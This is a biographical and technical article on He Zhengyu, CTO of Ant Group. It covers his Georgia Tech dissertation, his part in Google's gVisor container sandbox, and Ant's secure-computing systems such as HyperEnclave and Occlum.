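# He Zhengyu: career and work as Chief Technology Officer of Ant Group

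## Education, employers and appointment as CTO

He Zhengyu (何征宇, also written Zhengyu He in English; He is the family name) is a systems engineer and the Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of Ant Group, the Hangzhou company that runs the Alipay payment service. He studied in Beijing and at the Georgia Institute of Technology in Atlanta, worked on operating-system software at Google and joined Ant in 2018. His name is associated with gVisor, a Google program that isolates untrusted software from the computer it runs on; Ant's secure computing infrastructure; and Ling, Ant's family of large language models. His role in them ranged from writing software to managing its developers to representing it in public.

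Most accounts of his career come from Ant or from Alibaba's channels for engineers, and two of the more detailed ones are available in English as automated summaries. Independent reporting supplies a few dates and titles, which are most useful where the company's accounts omit them.

### Ant Group and its relation to Alibaba

Ant grew out of Alipay, a payment service that the e-commerce company Alibaba started in 2004. It now also offers consumers and small businesses credit, insurance and wealth management, according to the World Economic Forum's *Ant Group Co., Ltd*. The company was called Ant Financial until 2020. In November of that year, its planned share listing collapsed after Chinese regulators stepped in. According to *Ant Group's Quiet Return*, a CKGSB Knowledge article from a Beijing business school, Ant has since rebuilt itself partly through the Ling models and an AI assistant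 in Alipay.

Ant and Alibaba are legally separate companies, though the press often treats Ant as a part of Alibaba. Reuters, in *Alibaba's Ant Group appoints new chief technology officer* (2020), called it Alibaba's "fintech arm". Alibaba is a shareholder in Ant, and its interim report for the six months to September 2024 records dividends from Ant, as TechNode noted in *Former Cainiao Group CFO joins Ant Group as new CFO* (2025). Managers also move from one company to the other. Liu Zheng, Ant's new CFO in that report, joined Alibaba in 2010 and ran the finances of its logistics company, Cainiao, before moving to Ant. Wu Minzhi, who took charge of an enlarged Alipay division in September 2026, spent more than twenty years at Alibaba before joining Ant in 2021.

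According to public accounts of his career, He Zhengyu moved directly from Google to Ant, and none of them mentions a job at Alibaba itself. Alibaba's developer channel published a long interview with him, which may be why some readers think he worked there.

Ant spent 35.03 billion yuan on technology in 2025, according to 张 (2026) in *吴敏芝出任新支付宝事业群总裁兼任蚂蚁CPO，蚂蚁加速押注智能体商业*. This was 49.38% more than in 2024 and a record both in amount and as a share of revenue. The same article describes Ant as now organised around payments, finance and health, with AI supporting all three.

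### Degrees and dissertation

He earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at the Beijing Institute of Technology, according to his World Economic Forum profile, *He Zhengyu*. *From Google to Ant*, his interview with Alibaba's channel Alibaba Cloud Developer, gives more detail about his education. He attended an accelerated programme at the high school attached to Hunan Normal University and entered the Institute before he was 16. As a graduate student he had a mentor, Wei Ping, who cared more about solving a given problem than about publishing papers. He then went to Georgia Tech on a full scholarship. There he saw that graphics processors could help his research, had trouble buying them, and by his own account learned to go after resources himself.

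Sources disagree about the field of He's doctorate. The Forum's profile places it in Georgia Tech's School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, while *Ant Group Unveils World's Latest Trillion-Parameter Open-Source Language Model* (zhangxinyue, 2025), on the business site TMTPost, calls it a doctorate in computer science. The university's record of the dissertation gives a title, an adviser and a date but no school. The interview gives the field as "Computer Engineering", which at Georgia Tech belongs to the School of Electrical and Computer Engineering, while computer science has a separate college. Electrical and computer engineering is therefore better supported, and "computer science" is probably a journalist's shorthand.

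Bo Hong supervised the dissertation, which the university dates 27 March 2012. Its subject is multi-threaded computing, in which parts of one program, called threads, run at the same time on different cores of a processor. Threads that work on shared data have to coordinate, which takes more time as the number of threads grows. *On algorithm design and programming model for multi-threaded computing* (He, 2012) takes two approaches to reducing that time.

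One was the design of a parallel algorithm for the maximum flow problem, which is to find how much of something (water, traffic, data) a network can carry from a source to a destination when each link has a limited capacity. The classical push-relabel method gives each node u a height h(u) and tracks its excess e(u), the flow that has arrived there and not yet left. If u has excess, the link from u to v has spare capacity r(u,v), and h(u) = h(v) + 1, the method pushes the smaller of e(u) and r(u,v) to v. If the excess has nowhere lower to go, the method raises u to one step above the lowest neighbour that can still receive flow from u, and tries again. Different threads can work on different nodes, but two may try to change the same node at once. The earlier parallel version prevented this with locks, which admit one thread at a time, and barriers, where every thread waits for the rest, but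 He's version uses neither.

The method worked for maximum flow, but He found it hard to apply to other problems. The second half of his dissertation covers a more general tool, transactional memory, which lets a programmer mark a stretch of code as a transaction that the system runs as though no other thread existed. When two transactions access the same data, a contention manager decides which proceeds and which must wait or restart. He used queuing theory, the study of waiting lines, to model such systems mathematically and analyse their performance. He concluded that no fixed rule for settling conflicts performs well on all machines and for all kinds of work, and proposed a manager that measures the running program and adapts its rule.

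### Kernels, containers and virtual machines

The dissertation's abstract discusses programs that share a machine and the overhead of keeping them from interfering with one another, but it doesn't discuss security. Operating systems face the same problem on a larger scale. The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the processor, memory, disks and network connections and determines which programs may use them. An ordinary program can reach the hardware only through a system call. To open a file, it passes the file's name to the kernel. The processor switches into a privileged mode, the kernel checks permissions, and the program receives a number that stands for the open file. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a mistake in the code behind any of them may give an attacker a way in. A company that runs many programs on one machine usually separates them with virtual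 machines or containers. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and has its own kernel, so it isolates programs well but takes up memory and starts slowly. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a private view of the system, but shares a kernel with the other containers on the machine. This makes containers lighter and quicker but less secure, since one flaw in the shared kernel can expose the host and every container on it. Several projects try to combine the two approaches. Kata Containers, which Ant has used since 2019, puts each container into a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel (Li, 2025, *Inside Ant Group's Secure Container Platform*). gVisor, the project that He led at Google, places a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host.

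### Google and the first posts at Ant

According to the interview, he interned at Google before finishing his doctorate and later joined its kernel team. No public source gives his start date. His dissertation dates from March 2012 and he was at Ant in 2018, so he worked at Google for at most about six years after his doctorate.

The year He Zhengyu moved to Ant comes from zhangxinyue, and his first firmly dated post there comes from Ant's own technology channel, AntTech. On 15 December 2019 he spoke at OS2ATC, a Chinese conference on open-source operating systems. AntTech's summary of the talk, *Ant Financial's System Software Practices and Open‑Source Collaboration*, introduces him as an Ant Financial researcher and head of the system department. "Researcher" here is probably the senior grade of that name on the engineering ladder that Ant shared with Alibaba, not a laboratory post. The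 talk covered production software for databases, containers and protecting data in use.

By March 2021, almost three years after joining Ant, he headed the Trusted Native Technology Department, named after the company's programme for building security and reliability into its infrastructure. Someone else was still CTO. That month the World Economic Forum named him one of that year's 112 Young Global Leaders, a yearly selection of rising figures in business and public life. Alibaba Cloud Developer described him as the only representative of China's internet industry on the list, but Alibaba has a stake in Ant, and the claim depends on who counts as part of that industry.

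### The succession as CTO

That person was Ni Xingjun. Ant told Reuters in June 2020 that Ni, one of its earliest architects, would replace Hu Xi as CTO and that Hu was moving to another, unspecified post. Ni was still CTO in August 2022.

Ni's departure from the post is mentioned only in passing, in news about someone else. In June 2024 Jiang Guofei, a vice president of Ant and president of its subsidiary Ant Digital Technology, resigned for personal reasons. Zhao Wenbiao, previously known for his work on Alipay's risk-control systems, became the subsidiary's chief executive, and Ni became its chairman. ChainCatcher's *Ant Group Vice President Jiang Guofei resigns, Zhao Wenbiao takes over*, which relays a report from the Chinese financial paper Science and Technology Innovation Board Daily, calls Ni "Ant's former CTO". Coinlive, another aggregator, carried the same news, dated 17 June.

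Ni therefore left the post between August 2022 and June 2024. No announcement of He's appointment has come to light, so a more exact date would be a guess. Companies often change several senior posts at once, and the CTO may have changed in March 2024, when Ant made Han Xinyi, its finance chief since April 2020, president. TechNode's report on that promotion covers only Han and does not connect it with the CTO post.

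The window also assumes that He succeeded Ni directly. The phrase "former CTO" gives a latest date for Ni's departure but not, strictly, for He's arrival. Nobody else appears as CTO in between, so a direct handover is the natural reading, though a gap of some months is possible. Zhengyu He was CTO by 10 October 2025, when zhangxinyue, writing about the release of one of the Ling models, called He vice president and CTO of Ant and leader of the team behind the model.

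A month later, The Straits Times gave him the same title in *AI isn't the rival, the person who masters it is* (2025), its report on his speech to some 300 people at an employers' summit in Singapore. He told them they would lose out to people who had mastered AI, not to AI itself. The article, published on 10 November 2025, is the latest firmly dated confirmation that he held the post.

Later evidence that he is CTO is weaker. The World Economic Forum's Japanese site still lists him as CTO above a 2026 copyright line, but websites tend to update such lines automatically, and the profile itself is undated. Its wording seems older than the CTO title. It describes his current work as building a "financial-grade cloud-native computing platform" and credits him with bringing Ant to the fifth generation of its infrastructure, but it does not mention language models, which were why reporters were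 writing about him by late 2025.

Ant has meanwhile reorganised much of the company. On 21 September 2026 Han, by then chief executive, told staff that Alipay, the digital payments division and the credit-scoring business Zhima Credit would merge into a single Alipay Business Group under Wu Minzhi, who is also Ant's chief people officer. According to Yicai Global's *Ant Restructures Alipay to Speed Up Agentic Commerce Layout*, the merger was meant to speed up the development of agentic commerce, in which AI assistants arrange and pay for things on a user's behalf. Ant had begun reorganising its technical staff earlier in the year. 张 reported that Alipay had dissolved its user-experience technology department, moved the staff to the business lines and renamed its front-end engineers as full-stack developers of AI agents. Ant's online bank moved its software testers into development jobs. The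 coverage of these changes mentions neither He nor a new CTO, which is consistent with his having stayed in the post but does not confirm it.

He was leading the Ling team in October 2025, according to zhangxinyue. However, 智东西's *蚂蚁百灵负责人：AGI不止Coding一条路，好模型要走向真实世界* (2026), an interview from a technology conference in September 2026, names Xiting (西亭) as head of both the Ling models and Ant's department for basic AI technology. The two descriptions can both be right, since a CTO may have overall responsibility for a team that somebody else runs from day to day, and the team may also have changed hands during the year.

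## Google and the gVisor sandbox

gVisor is a sandbox, a confined space for running programs that may be hostile. Google released it as open-source software on 2 May 2018, the year He moved to Ant. Google's engineers had already worked on it privately for five years, according to *Updates in container isolation* (2018), a conference report on anarc.at that first appeared in Linux Weekly News.

The main danger is the kernel that containers share. Linux already confines containers in several ways. Namespaces give a container a private view of files, processes and network interfaces, control groups limit its use of processor time and memory, and seccomp filters block system calls that an administrator has not allowed. But the kernel that enforces these limits also carries out the container's calls, so a flaw in an allowed call can let an attacker past all of them. Dawn Chen and He Zhengyu, both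 then at Google, gave a talk at KubeCon Europe that week, *Container Isolation at Scale*, in which they counted 2,046 known vulnerabilities in Linux since 1999, including 257 that let an attacker gain privileges. Filters are also hard to write, because someone has to work out beforehand which calls a program needs. Lacasse (2018) pointed out in Google's announcement of the release, *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime*, that filters do little good when the flaw is in one of those calls.

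Google's engineers wrote gVisor's second kernel, the Sentry, from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The Sentry handles the container's system calls itself, and Linux's filters and namespaces confine the Sentry. To take over the machine, an attacker would normally have to gain control of the Sentry and then find another flaw in the host kernel.

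### How a program in the sandbox opens a file

If a program in a gVisor container opens /data/accounts.txt, it makes the usual Linux system call, openat, with the path as an argument. In an ordinary container, the host kernel would then look for the file, but in gVisor a seccomp filter stops the call first. The host kernel sends the program's thread a signal, which starts a small piece of gVisor code inside the program's process. That code writes the request into memory shared with the Sentry and waits for the result. This way of intercepting calls, named Systrap, is now the default. *Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) described it when Google introduced it.

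The Sentry has its own version of openat, which works out what the path refers to. Some files exist only inside the sandbox, such as those under /proc, where Linux presents information about running processes. The Sentry opens these itself. Opening a file on the machine's disk also involves the Gofer, a process that runs outside the sandbox and has access to the container's files.

For years the Sentry couldn't open files on the host. It sent a request to the Gofer, which opened the file and either passed back a file descriptor (the number that identifies an open file) or carried out the reads and writes itself. According to gVisor (2019), a design account on the project's blog, the developers chose this design because many attacks on a host manipulate files or their paths. It was slow, and in June 2023 the project made a faster method, directfs, the default. The Gofer now gives the Sentry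 descriptors for the container's top-level directories, and the Sentry opens files below them with its own calls to the host kernel. It can't follow symbolic links out of those directories or move above them.

*Faster filesystem access with Directfs* (Ranjan, 2023) reports that, in tests, directfs made looking up a file's details more than twice as fast and cut the time taken by a set of realistic workloads by 12%. The change also weakened one of the barriers, because the Sentry now holds file privileges it used to lack. Ranjan acknowledged that gVisor now depends less on system-call filters and more on Linux's own isolation of file systems. Administrators who prefer the stricter arrangement can switch directfs off, as gVisor's *Filesystem* guide explains.

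Once the file is open, the Sentry returns a number to the program, which continues as if Linux had handled the call. With directfs on, the host kernel has delivered a signal and opened a file for the Sentry, but it has not acted on the program's own openat call. Later reads may also lead to host calls, but the Sentry sets their arguments. Other requests need no data from the host. For example, when a program looks up its own process number, the Sentry reads it from an internal table. In 2019 Linux had about 350 system calls. The Sentry implemented 237 of them using at most 68 host calls, though directfs has since added file operations to the host calls it may make.

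### Isolation and cost compared

| | Ordinary container | gVisor | Virtual machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel that handles the program's calls | The host's, common to all containers | The Sentry, one per sandbox | A full guest kernel |
| Usual way out to the host | A flaw in the host kernel | A flaw in the Sentry, then one in the host kernel | A flaw in the hypervisor or its imitation devices |
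| Memory | As much as the program needs | The same, plus the Sentry's own | Usually a fixed allocation, including a guest kernel |
| Main cost | Weak isolation | Slower system calls, some missing features | Memory and start-up time |

At KubeCon, Chen and He reported that gVisor took 150 milliseconds to start and added 15 megabytes of memory overhead. They measured both with programs that do almost nothing, so the figures are a minimum. According to anarc.at, Kata Containers started about as fast but used more memory. Chen and He said gVisor suited large numbers of small containers but was a poor choice for trusted software, which doesn't need the protection, and for programs that make many system calls or need direct access to hardware. gVisor slows pure computation much less, because ordinary memory access has no added overhead once the Sentry has set it up, according to gVisor's *Performance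 Guide*.

gVisor's other drawback was limited compatibility. In 2018 the Sentry implemented 211 of the 319 system calls on 64-bit Intel-type processors. The database PostgreSQL didn't run, because gVisor lacked a type of shared memory that PostgreSQL needs.

It is harder to say whether gVisor is safer than a virtual machine, and gVisor's *Security Model* does not rank them. A virtual machine relies on software that imitates disks, network cards and other devices, and this software has flaws of its own. gVisor doesn't need that software, but it uses the host kernel more directly. Neither stops attacks such as Spectre, which exploit the processor itself. gVisor also can't prevent a hijacked program from misusing data that its sandbox is allowed to reach. There is some evidence from practice that the extra kernel helps. Brewer (2020), in *gVisor*, wrote that a newly disclosed Linux flaw had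 not affected customers of the Google products that use the sandbox. Brewer was a Google vice president, so he was not an independent source, but his claim is plausible because gVisor's design should contain this kind of flaw.

### He's part in the project

Alibaba Cloud Developer wrote that He Zhengyu founded the gVisor project, while zhangxinyue wrote that he led it. Both accounts appeared after he joined Ant, and neither cites a record from Google.

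Google's 2018 publicity for gVisor featured people other than He Zhengyu. Nicolas Lacasse signed the announcement, which does not mention He. Two weeks later, Lacasse and a colleague, Yoshi Tamura, discussed the project on Google's container-software podcast, Kubernetes Podcast (*gVisor, with Nicolas Lacasse and Yoshi Tamura*, 2018). A conference biography, QCon SF's *Speaker*, describes Adin Scannell as leading the gVisor team at Google, but it is undated, so it doesn't rule out He as an earlier leader. Scannell spoke for Google on container isolation at the North American KubeCon later in 2018 (Allclair and Scannell, *Recent Advancements in Container Isolation*, 2018). He may have taken over when He Zhengyu left, or the two could have led different parts of the work at the same time.

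The best evidence for He's involvement is his talk with Chen, the detailed technical presentation of gVisor at the conference where Google launched it. anarc.at attributes the start-up and memory figures to He by name. Google is unlikely to have given that talk to someone with a minor part in the project, but the slides list him only as a speaker, without a title. They show that he worked on gVisor and represented it in public, and they make it plausible that he led it.

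The claim that he founded gVisor is weaker. If it was developed privately for five years, work began around 2013, about a year after he finished his dissertation. He could have been at Google by then, but his start date is unknown, and no known patent or early project record names him as the originator.

### gVisor in production at Ant

Ant became one of gVisor's large users. By December 2021, it had more than 100,000 gVisor instances in production and had relied on them during the Singles' Day shopping festivals, according to *Running gVisor in Production at Scale in Ant* (Tan and He, 2021). Ant engineers Jianfeng Tan and Yong He, who is not He Zhengyu, wrote the post. It doesn't mention He Zhengyu, though the department he headed in March 2021 worked on secure containers.

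Of the applications that Ant ran on gVisor, 70% had less than 1% overhead and another 25% had less than 3%. Some of the most important ones, which the engineers had tuned specially, ran faster than in ordinary containers. The post gives no figure for the remaining 5% and doesn't state whether the overhead was in processor time or delay. Ant got these results after a great deal of tuning, so another company could not expect the same from a standard installation.

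Part of the overhead comes from interception itself. Tan and He timed getpid, the call that returns a process number, because it does almost no work beyond entering and leaving the kernel:

| Set-up | Time per call (nanoseconds) |
|---|---|
| Linux | 62 |
| Linux with protection against the Meltdown processor flaw | 236 |
| gVisor using KVM, Linux's support for virtual machines | 830 |
| gVisor using ptrace, a debugging interface | 6,249 |

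With KVM, the focus of Ant's analysis, a call took about 13 times as long as on plain Linux but only 3.5 times as long as on the protected version. Most of Ant's applications made fewer than 200,000 calls a second. At 200,000, the extra 768 nanoseconds per call add up to about 0.15 seconds of processor time every second, or roughly 2% of an eight-core container. That is consistent with the 2–3% the engineers found in their profiles. The delay matters more when a customer request passes through a long chain of services, because each one adds to it.

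Other calls take longer because they go further. Many stay within the Sentry, some lead to a call to the host kernel, and the slowest involve an exchange with the Gofer. To find the slow calls in running applications, Tan and He changed KVM so that Linux's standard profiling tool could record the Sentry like any other process. They found, for example, that when a program appended to a shared file, the Sentry repeatedly checked the file's length with the Gofer. They proposed a separate file handle for such writes. They also extended a small library that handles certain calls inside the program, without entering the Sentry.

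The Go runtime, which manages memory, timers and threads in every Go program, also caused delays, though less visibly. Its designers had not intended it as the basis of a kernel. By default, gVisor allowed as many parallel Go threads as the host had processor cores, even when a container could use only a few, and wasted time waking threads and putting them back to sleep. Ant set the limit to match the container's core count, which was 4, 8 or 16, and made the scheduler wake fewer threads. Its engineers also cut the number of timer groups from 64 to 4 and reduced timer precision from nanoseconds to milliseconds, which most of their applications could tolerate. Go's developers later redesigned the timers, and in 2021 Tan and He had not yet worked out how to carry that change over.

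### Systrap and the project since 2023

The ptrace method needed replacing because it was slow. In Ant's measurements, a system call took about 100 times as long as on plain Linux. KVM was much faster, but it needs virtualization support and loses much of its advantage inside a virtual machine, where most cloud customers run their software. Systrap, which Google released in April 2023, works without virtualization. It is faster than ptrace mainly because the program and the Sentry exchange requests through shared memory.

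On x86 processors, programs commonly make a system call with two instructions that together occupy seven bytes, just enough room for a jump to another address. After Systrap intercepts such a call once, it can overwrite both instructions with a jump to gVisor's own code, so later calls from that place skip the filter and the signal. Systrap became the default in mid-2023, and the project no longer supports ptrace. gVisor's *Platform Guide* still recommends KVM on physical machines.

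The project now promotes gVisor mainly for running AI agents and the code they write. Its list of users includes Anthropic and OpenAI, which use it to run code, and Google, which runs millions of sandboxes a day. Tencent also runs millions a day, to train agents. In April 2026, Tencent engineers reported on gVisor's blog that they had run 74,379 programming tests in ordinary containers and in gVisor. The pass rate was 86.78% in the containers. In gVisor it was 85.18% at first and 86.91% after the engineers fixed the faults they found, so the features missing in 2018 had become a small problem, at least for this kind of work.

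gVisor can also use graphics processors now, another limit that Chen and He had described. It does this by relaying requests to the host's drivers, according to gVisor's *The Sandbox Kernel for Agents*, which exposes some host code that the sandbox otherwise keeps out of reach. In September 2026 the developers added support for systemd, the program that starts and manages services on most Linux systems. On 2 October they announced that the project was being donated to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, with a corresponding change in how it is governed, as gVisor's blog records. Ant is still on the list of users, but its entry only repeats the 2021 post and gives no newer figures.

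## Secure infrastructure at Ant Group

gVisor protects a computer from the programs that run on it. Ant also had the opposite problem: protecting programs and customers' data from the computer, including the people who operate it.

According to AntTech's summary of his December 2019 talk, He Zhengyu said Ant's system software had to handle huge volumes of data, stay available more than 99.999% of the time and keep customers' money completely safe. Availability of 99.999% allows about five minutes of downtime a year. About 1.3 billion people use Ant and its partners, according to the World Economic Forum.

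He gave two examples of how Ant was meeting these demands. Programs had become less well separated when Ant moved them from virtual machines to containers, so it added a layer between the containers and the host, at the level of the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. This layer limits the damage a hostile program can do and lets Ant audit programs in more detail. The other example was confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it. Ant wanted it for blockchain services and for "shared intelligence", in which several organisations analyse their data jointly without showing it to one another.

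### Trusted Native

Fifteen months later, Alibaba Cloud Developer presented such efforts as parts of one programme, Trusted Native. Ant had first bought Oracle databases and written services in PHP, mainly concerned with making them work and keeping them running. It then built its own database, OceanBase, and other shared software, and concentrated on reliability before turning to privacy and security. Trusted Native was meant to build both into the infrastructure, so that engineers could write secure applications without being security specialists. Alibaba Cloud Developer compared this with TensorFlow, Google's software library, which made machine learning accessible to many more programmers.

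The shared layer lets a few specialists fix a flaw once for every application that relies on it, but a flaw in that layer can also expose all of those applications.

Ant's service mesh puts a small program, a proxy, beside each application to handle its network traffic, so engineers can change how services communicate without rewriting the applications. Ant ran it on more than 100,000 containers, where it used about 5% more processor time and added less than 0.2 milliseconds of delay, according to a summary on BestHub. Some services became 7% faster.

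The containers run under Kubernetes, which assigns them to machines, called nodes, and replaces them when a node fails. Alibaba Cloud Developer credits He with leading the construction of "one of the world's largest" production clusters, but this claim comes from the company's side and doesn't include the number of nodes. Four years later, the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which oversees Kubernetes, gave a figure in *Recognized for pioneering cloud native scalability and shaping the future* (2025), its announcement of an award to Ant. It credited Ant with scaling Kubernetes to 15,000 nodes using only standard components. The announcement doesn't compare this with other companies' clusters, and Ant is a Gold member of the foundation.

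For stronger isolation, Ant uses Kata Containers as well as gVisor. Kata's core team joined the company in 2019, according to the OpenInfra Foundation's *Meet Ant Group* (2025), an article by Ant's open-source office. Xu Wang, one of Kata's founders, is in charge of Ant's container infrastructure, according to his conference biography, Sched's *Xu Wang*. Ant values Kata's separate kernels partly because they even out the performance of programs that share a machine. The Linux Foundation says Ant's machines run many versions of the Linux kernel, which makes it hard to apply one security policy to all of them.

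Trusted Native also includes special hardware and the software that runs mini-programs, which are small applications inside a larger one such as Alipay. The hardware described in AntTech's *Interview with Ant Group's Trusted Native Team* includes custom chips that check a machine's software as it starts, accelerators for cryptography, and ready-made machines for blockchain and privacy computing. Ant developed some of its chips with Pingtouge, Alibaba's chip company. Neither account gives performance figures or quantities for the hardware.

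### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and networks, but a program normally has to decrypt data to work on it. At that point, anyone who controls the machine's kernel can read it. A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects the data in an area, often called an enclave, that other software on the machine cannot read or change. In *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer*, Michaud, Ramezanian and colleagues (2025) define a TEE as an environment that provides hardware-assisted assurance that data stays secret and that nobody alters the data or the code. They assume an attacker who controls all the ordinary software, from the bootloader to the hypervisor. But an enclave can't protect data if the program inside it has a flaw that lets an attacker in, or stop an operator from switching off the machine.

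Remote attestation lets a customer check that a distant enclave is genuine and runs the right program. As the enclave loads, a trusted part of the machine calculates a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. The machine signs the hash with a key that the customer can trace to genuine hardware. The customer checks the signature, compares the hash with the expected one and only then sends the data. Attestation doesn't show that the program is safe, so somebody still has to inspect it.

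### HyperEnclave

In 2022 the most prominent trusted execution environment was Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which requires Intel processors. *HyperEnclave* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presented an alternative for ordinary processors from several makers. He Zhengyu is the last of its seven authors, who worked at Ant, Tsinghua University and institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Computer science papers often list a senior member of the group last, which suggests that he supervised the work and did not write most of the code. The security company CertiK attributes HyperEnclave to Ant's "Trust Native Technology team", evidently the department he headed in 2021.

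Jia and colleagues objected that most TEEs depend on a single manufacturer's closed design, which changes slowly and is hard for outsiders to audit. Cryptographic methods, by contrast, use public algorithms and run on any hardware. Ant probably also wanted to depend less on American suppliers. AntTech calls HyperEnclave a platform specifically for China. HyperEnclave's documentation, as copied by Ecosyste.ms, lists processors from the Chinese makers Hygon and Zhaoxin as well as from Intel and AMD.

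HyperEnclave uses the virtualization features that most server processors have. Linux starts first and, before it accepts any outside input, loads RustMonitor, a small hypervisor of about 7,500 lines of code. Its developers wrote it mostly in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. RustMonitor takes over the processor's most privileged mode and moves Linux into a virtual machine. Linux still schedules programs and operates the disks and network, but can no longer access the memory reserved for RustMonitor and the enclaves.

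RustMonitor enforces this separation through page tables, the maps that a processor uses to turn a program's memory addresses into physical locations. With SGX, the untrusted operating system manages the enclave's page table. It can't read the enclave's memory, but it can make parts of that memory unavailable and track which parts the enclave accesses, which sometimes reveals secrets. RustMonitor prevents this by managing the enclaves' page tables itself. An enclave exchanges data with its application only through a shared buffer, so a malicious enclave can't read the rest of the application's memory. The buffer requires an extra copy of the data, which made calls into an enclave 8% to 21% slower when they carried 16 kilobytes.

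For attestation, HyperEnclave relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that nearly all PC and server makers include. Software can't set a TPM's measurement registers to values of its choice. It can only extend them, which replaces the old value r with a hash of r and the new measurement m:

r′ = H(r ‖ m)

The final value therefore depends on every component loaded and on their order. The machine measures its firmware, bootloader, Linux kernel and RustMonitor in this way. RustMonitor then creates a key pair, adds the public key to the TPM's record and signs each enclave's fingerprint with the private key. By checking the TPM's signature, the start-up record and RustMonitor's signature, a customer can trace the enclave back to the TPM, which need not come from the processor's maker.

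### Operating modes and speed

SGX runs every enclave as an unprivileged program. HyperEnclave lets developers choose between three modes, which differ in the time needed to enter and leave the enclave and in what the enclave can do for itself:

| Mode | Where the enclave runs | Call into the enclave (processor cycles) | Call out of it (cycles) | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest user | In a virtual machine, without privileges | 9,480 | 4,920 | Heavy computation |
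| Host user | Outside a virtual machine, without privileges | 8,440 | 4,120 | Frequent input and output |
| Privileged | In a virtual machine, with its own page tables | 9,700 | 5,260 | Programs that handle many memory faults |
| Intel SGX, for comparison | As part of an ordinary program | 14,432 | 12,432 | |

Host user mode is fastest because it uses ordinary system calls, which took about 120 cycles on the test machine, compared with about 880 for a call from a virtual machine to its hypervisor. But because the enclave runs outside a virtual machine, a malicious enclave has one less barrier to get through to gain full control.

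A privileged enclave can handle many errors without exiting. It recovered from an illegal instruction in 258 cycles, compared with 17,490 in guest user mode and 28,561 on SGX. This helps languages such as Java, whose memory management deliberately triggers faults to track which parts of memory are in use.

Jia and colleagues also tested complete programs. The table gives their speed as a share of the same program's speed without protection:

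| Program | HyperEnclave | SGX |
|---|---|---|
| NBench, a set of calculations | About 99% | About 97% |
| SQLite, a database, with little data | Over 95% | About 75% |
| SQLite with more than about 90 megabytes | Over 95% | About 50% |
| Lighttpd, a web server | 69–78% (guest user), 81–88% (host user) | 51–63% |
| Redis, a database with many network requests | 72% (guest user), 89% (host user) | 48% |

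The comparison somewhat favours HyperEnclave. HyperEnclave ran on a large AMD server and SGX on a smaller Intel machine, so only the relative slowdowns are comparable. The Intel machine checked its memory for tampering, which AMD's encryption didn't do, and the researchers suspect this explains SQLite's results. Some of the extra speed may therefore have come from weaker protection against physical attacks.

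### What customers still have to trust

HyperEnclave reduces dependence on chip makers but can't remove it, because a faulty or malicious processor could defeat every protection above it. Customers also have to trust the TPM and the first code that runs at power-on, as well as Linux until RustMonitor takes over. Jia and colleagues assume that nobody physically attacks the machine during startup. They suggest having a trusted party supervise startup with a hardware security device, or hardening Linux and turning on memory encryption early. Either is feasible in a data centre, but a customer who distrusts the operator would still need assurance about startup. HyperEnclave also leaves out defences against attacks such as Spectre.

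RustMonitor's small size makes mathematical proof practical, at least in part. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Rust Implementation of Page Tables in a Software Enclave Hypervisor*, studied its memory management with Coq, a program that checks proofs. He Zhengyu is again the last author, this time of fifteen. They proved the main steps of a property called noninterference. Let V(p, σ) stand for everything enclave p may observe when the machine is in state σ. If

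V(p, σ₁) = V(p, σ₂),

then p's observations must still be equal after the machine takes the same kind of step from both states. Suppose the two states differ only in a secret number held by another enclave, 41 in one and 42 in the other. If p could learn the number and load it into a register, its observations would differ and the property would fail. The proof treats data in the shared buffer separately, since enclaves use it to communicate openly.

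The verification took about three person-years and dealt with modules that contain 2,130 of HyperEnclave's 5,881 lines of code. In the main memory module, the researchers verified 49 of 77 functions. They left out attestation and the calls that enter and leave an enclave, and they checked by hand the 105 blocks of code where Rust's usual safety rules don't fully apply. They used a version from early 2022, not the one Ant later published. HyperEnclave's documentation calls it the first commercial Rust hypervisor "that has been formally verified", which is an overstatement because the proof covers only one part of the system.

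### Occlum

Intel's standard tools require developers to divide a program into a part that runs inside the SGX enclave and a part that runs outside. Occlum, a library operating system, removes most of this work by running inside the enclave and handling the program's system calls there, much as the Sentry does in gVisor. In his 2019 talk, He said Occlum could move TensorFlow Lite, a small version of Google's machine-learning software, into an enclave within a minute.

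He represented Occlum in public, but he did not co-write the paper that introduced it. *Occlum* (Shen, Tian and colleagues, 2020) has eight authors from Tsinghua, Ant and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and its equal lead contributors were Youren Shen of Tsinghua and Hongliang Tian of Ant. Alibaba Cloud Developer says Ant released Occlum under He's leadership, which fits a manager's role. The repository dates from November 2018, the year he joined Ant.

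Earlier systems gave each process its own enclave. In one of them, Graphene-SGX, starting a process took nearly 10,000 times as long as on Linux. Occlum puts all of a program's processes in one enclave. Its compiler inserts checks that confine each process to its own memory, and a separate verifier confirms that the checks are there before the program runs. The checks slowed heavy computation by 36% on average, but applications with many processes ran up to 500 times as fast as on Graphene-SGX. Developers have to recompile their programs for Occlum. They also have to replace fork, the call a Linux process uses to copy itself, because Occlum's processes share one address space.

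### The two projects since 2023

In his 2019 talk, He called open source a means to an end and warned of "Galápagos syndrome", in which software stagnates because a company develops it privately. Ant published both systems, but HyperEnclave attracted little outside development. Ant released it in July 2023 and moved it in September 2024 to Asterinas, a project to write a Linux-compatible kernel in Rust. By January 2025, other developers had made only four working copies of the new repository. Ecosyste.ms records changes that month, but its data on the repository ends there, so development may have continued.

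Dai and colleagues report that HyperEnclave was used in production for cloud services in 2022, but Michaud and colleagues still classed it as a research system in December 2025. Both could be right if Ant is its main user.

Occlum drew more interest, with 63 contributors by late 2025, and the Confidential Computing Consortium (2021) included it among its projects. The *Occlum* page on LFX Insights, the Linux Foundation's data service, now lists the project as archived, with the status "Emeritus". Work had slowed to two changes in the 90 days before 11 August 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, but the Occlum project's own page shows an update on 5 February 2026. Asterinas offers Occlum and HyperEnclave as parts of a single set of confidential-computing tools.

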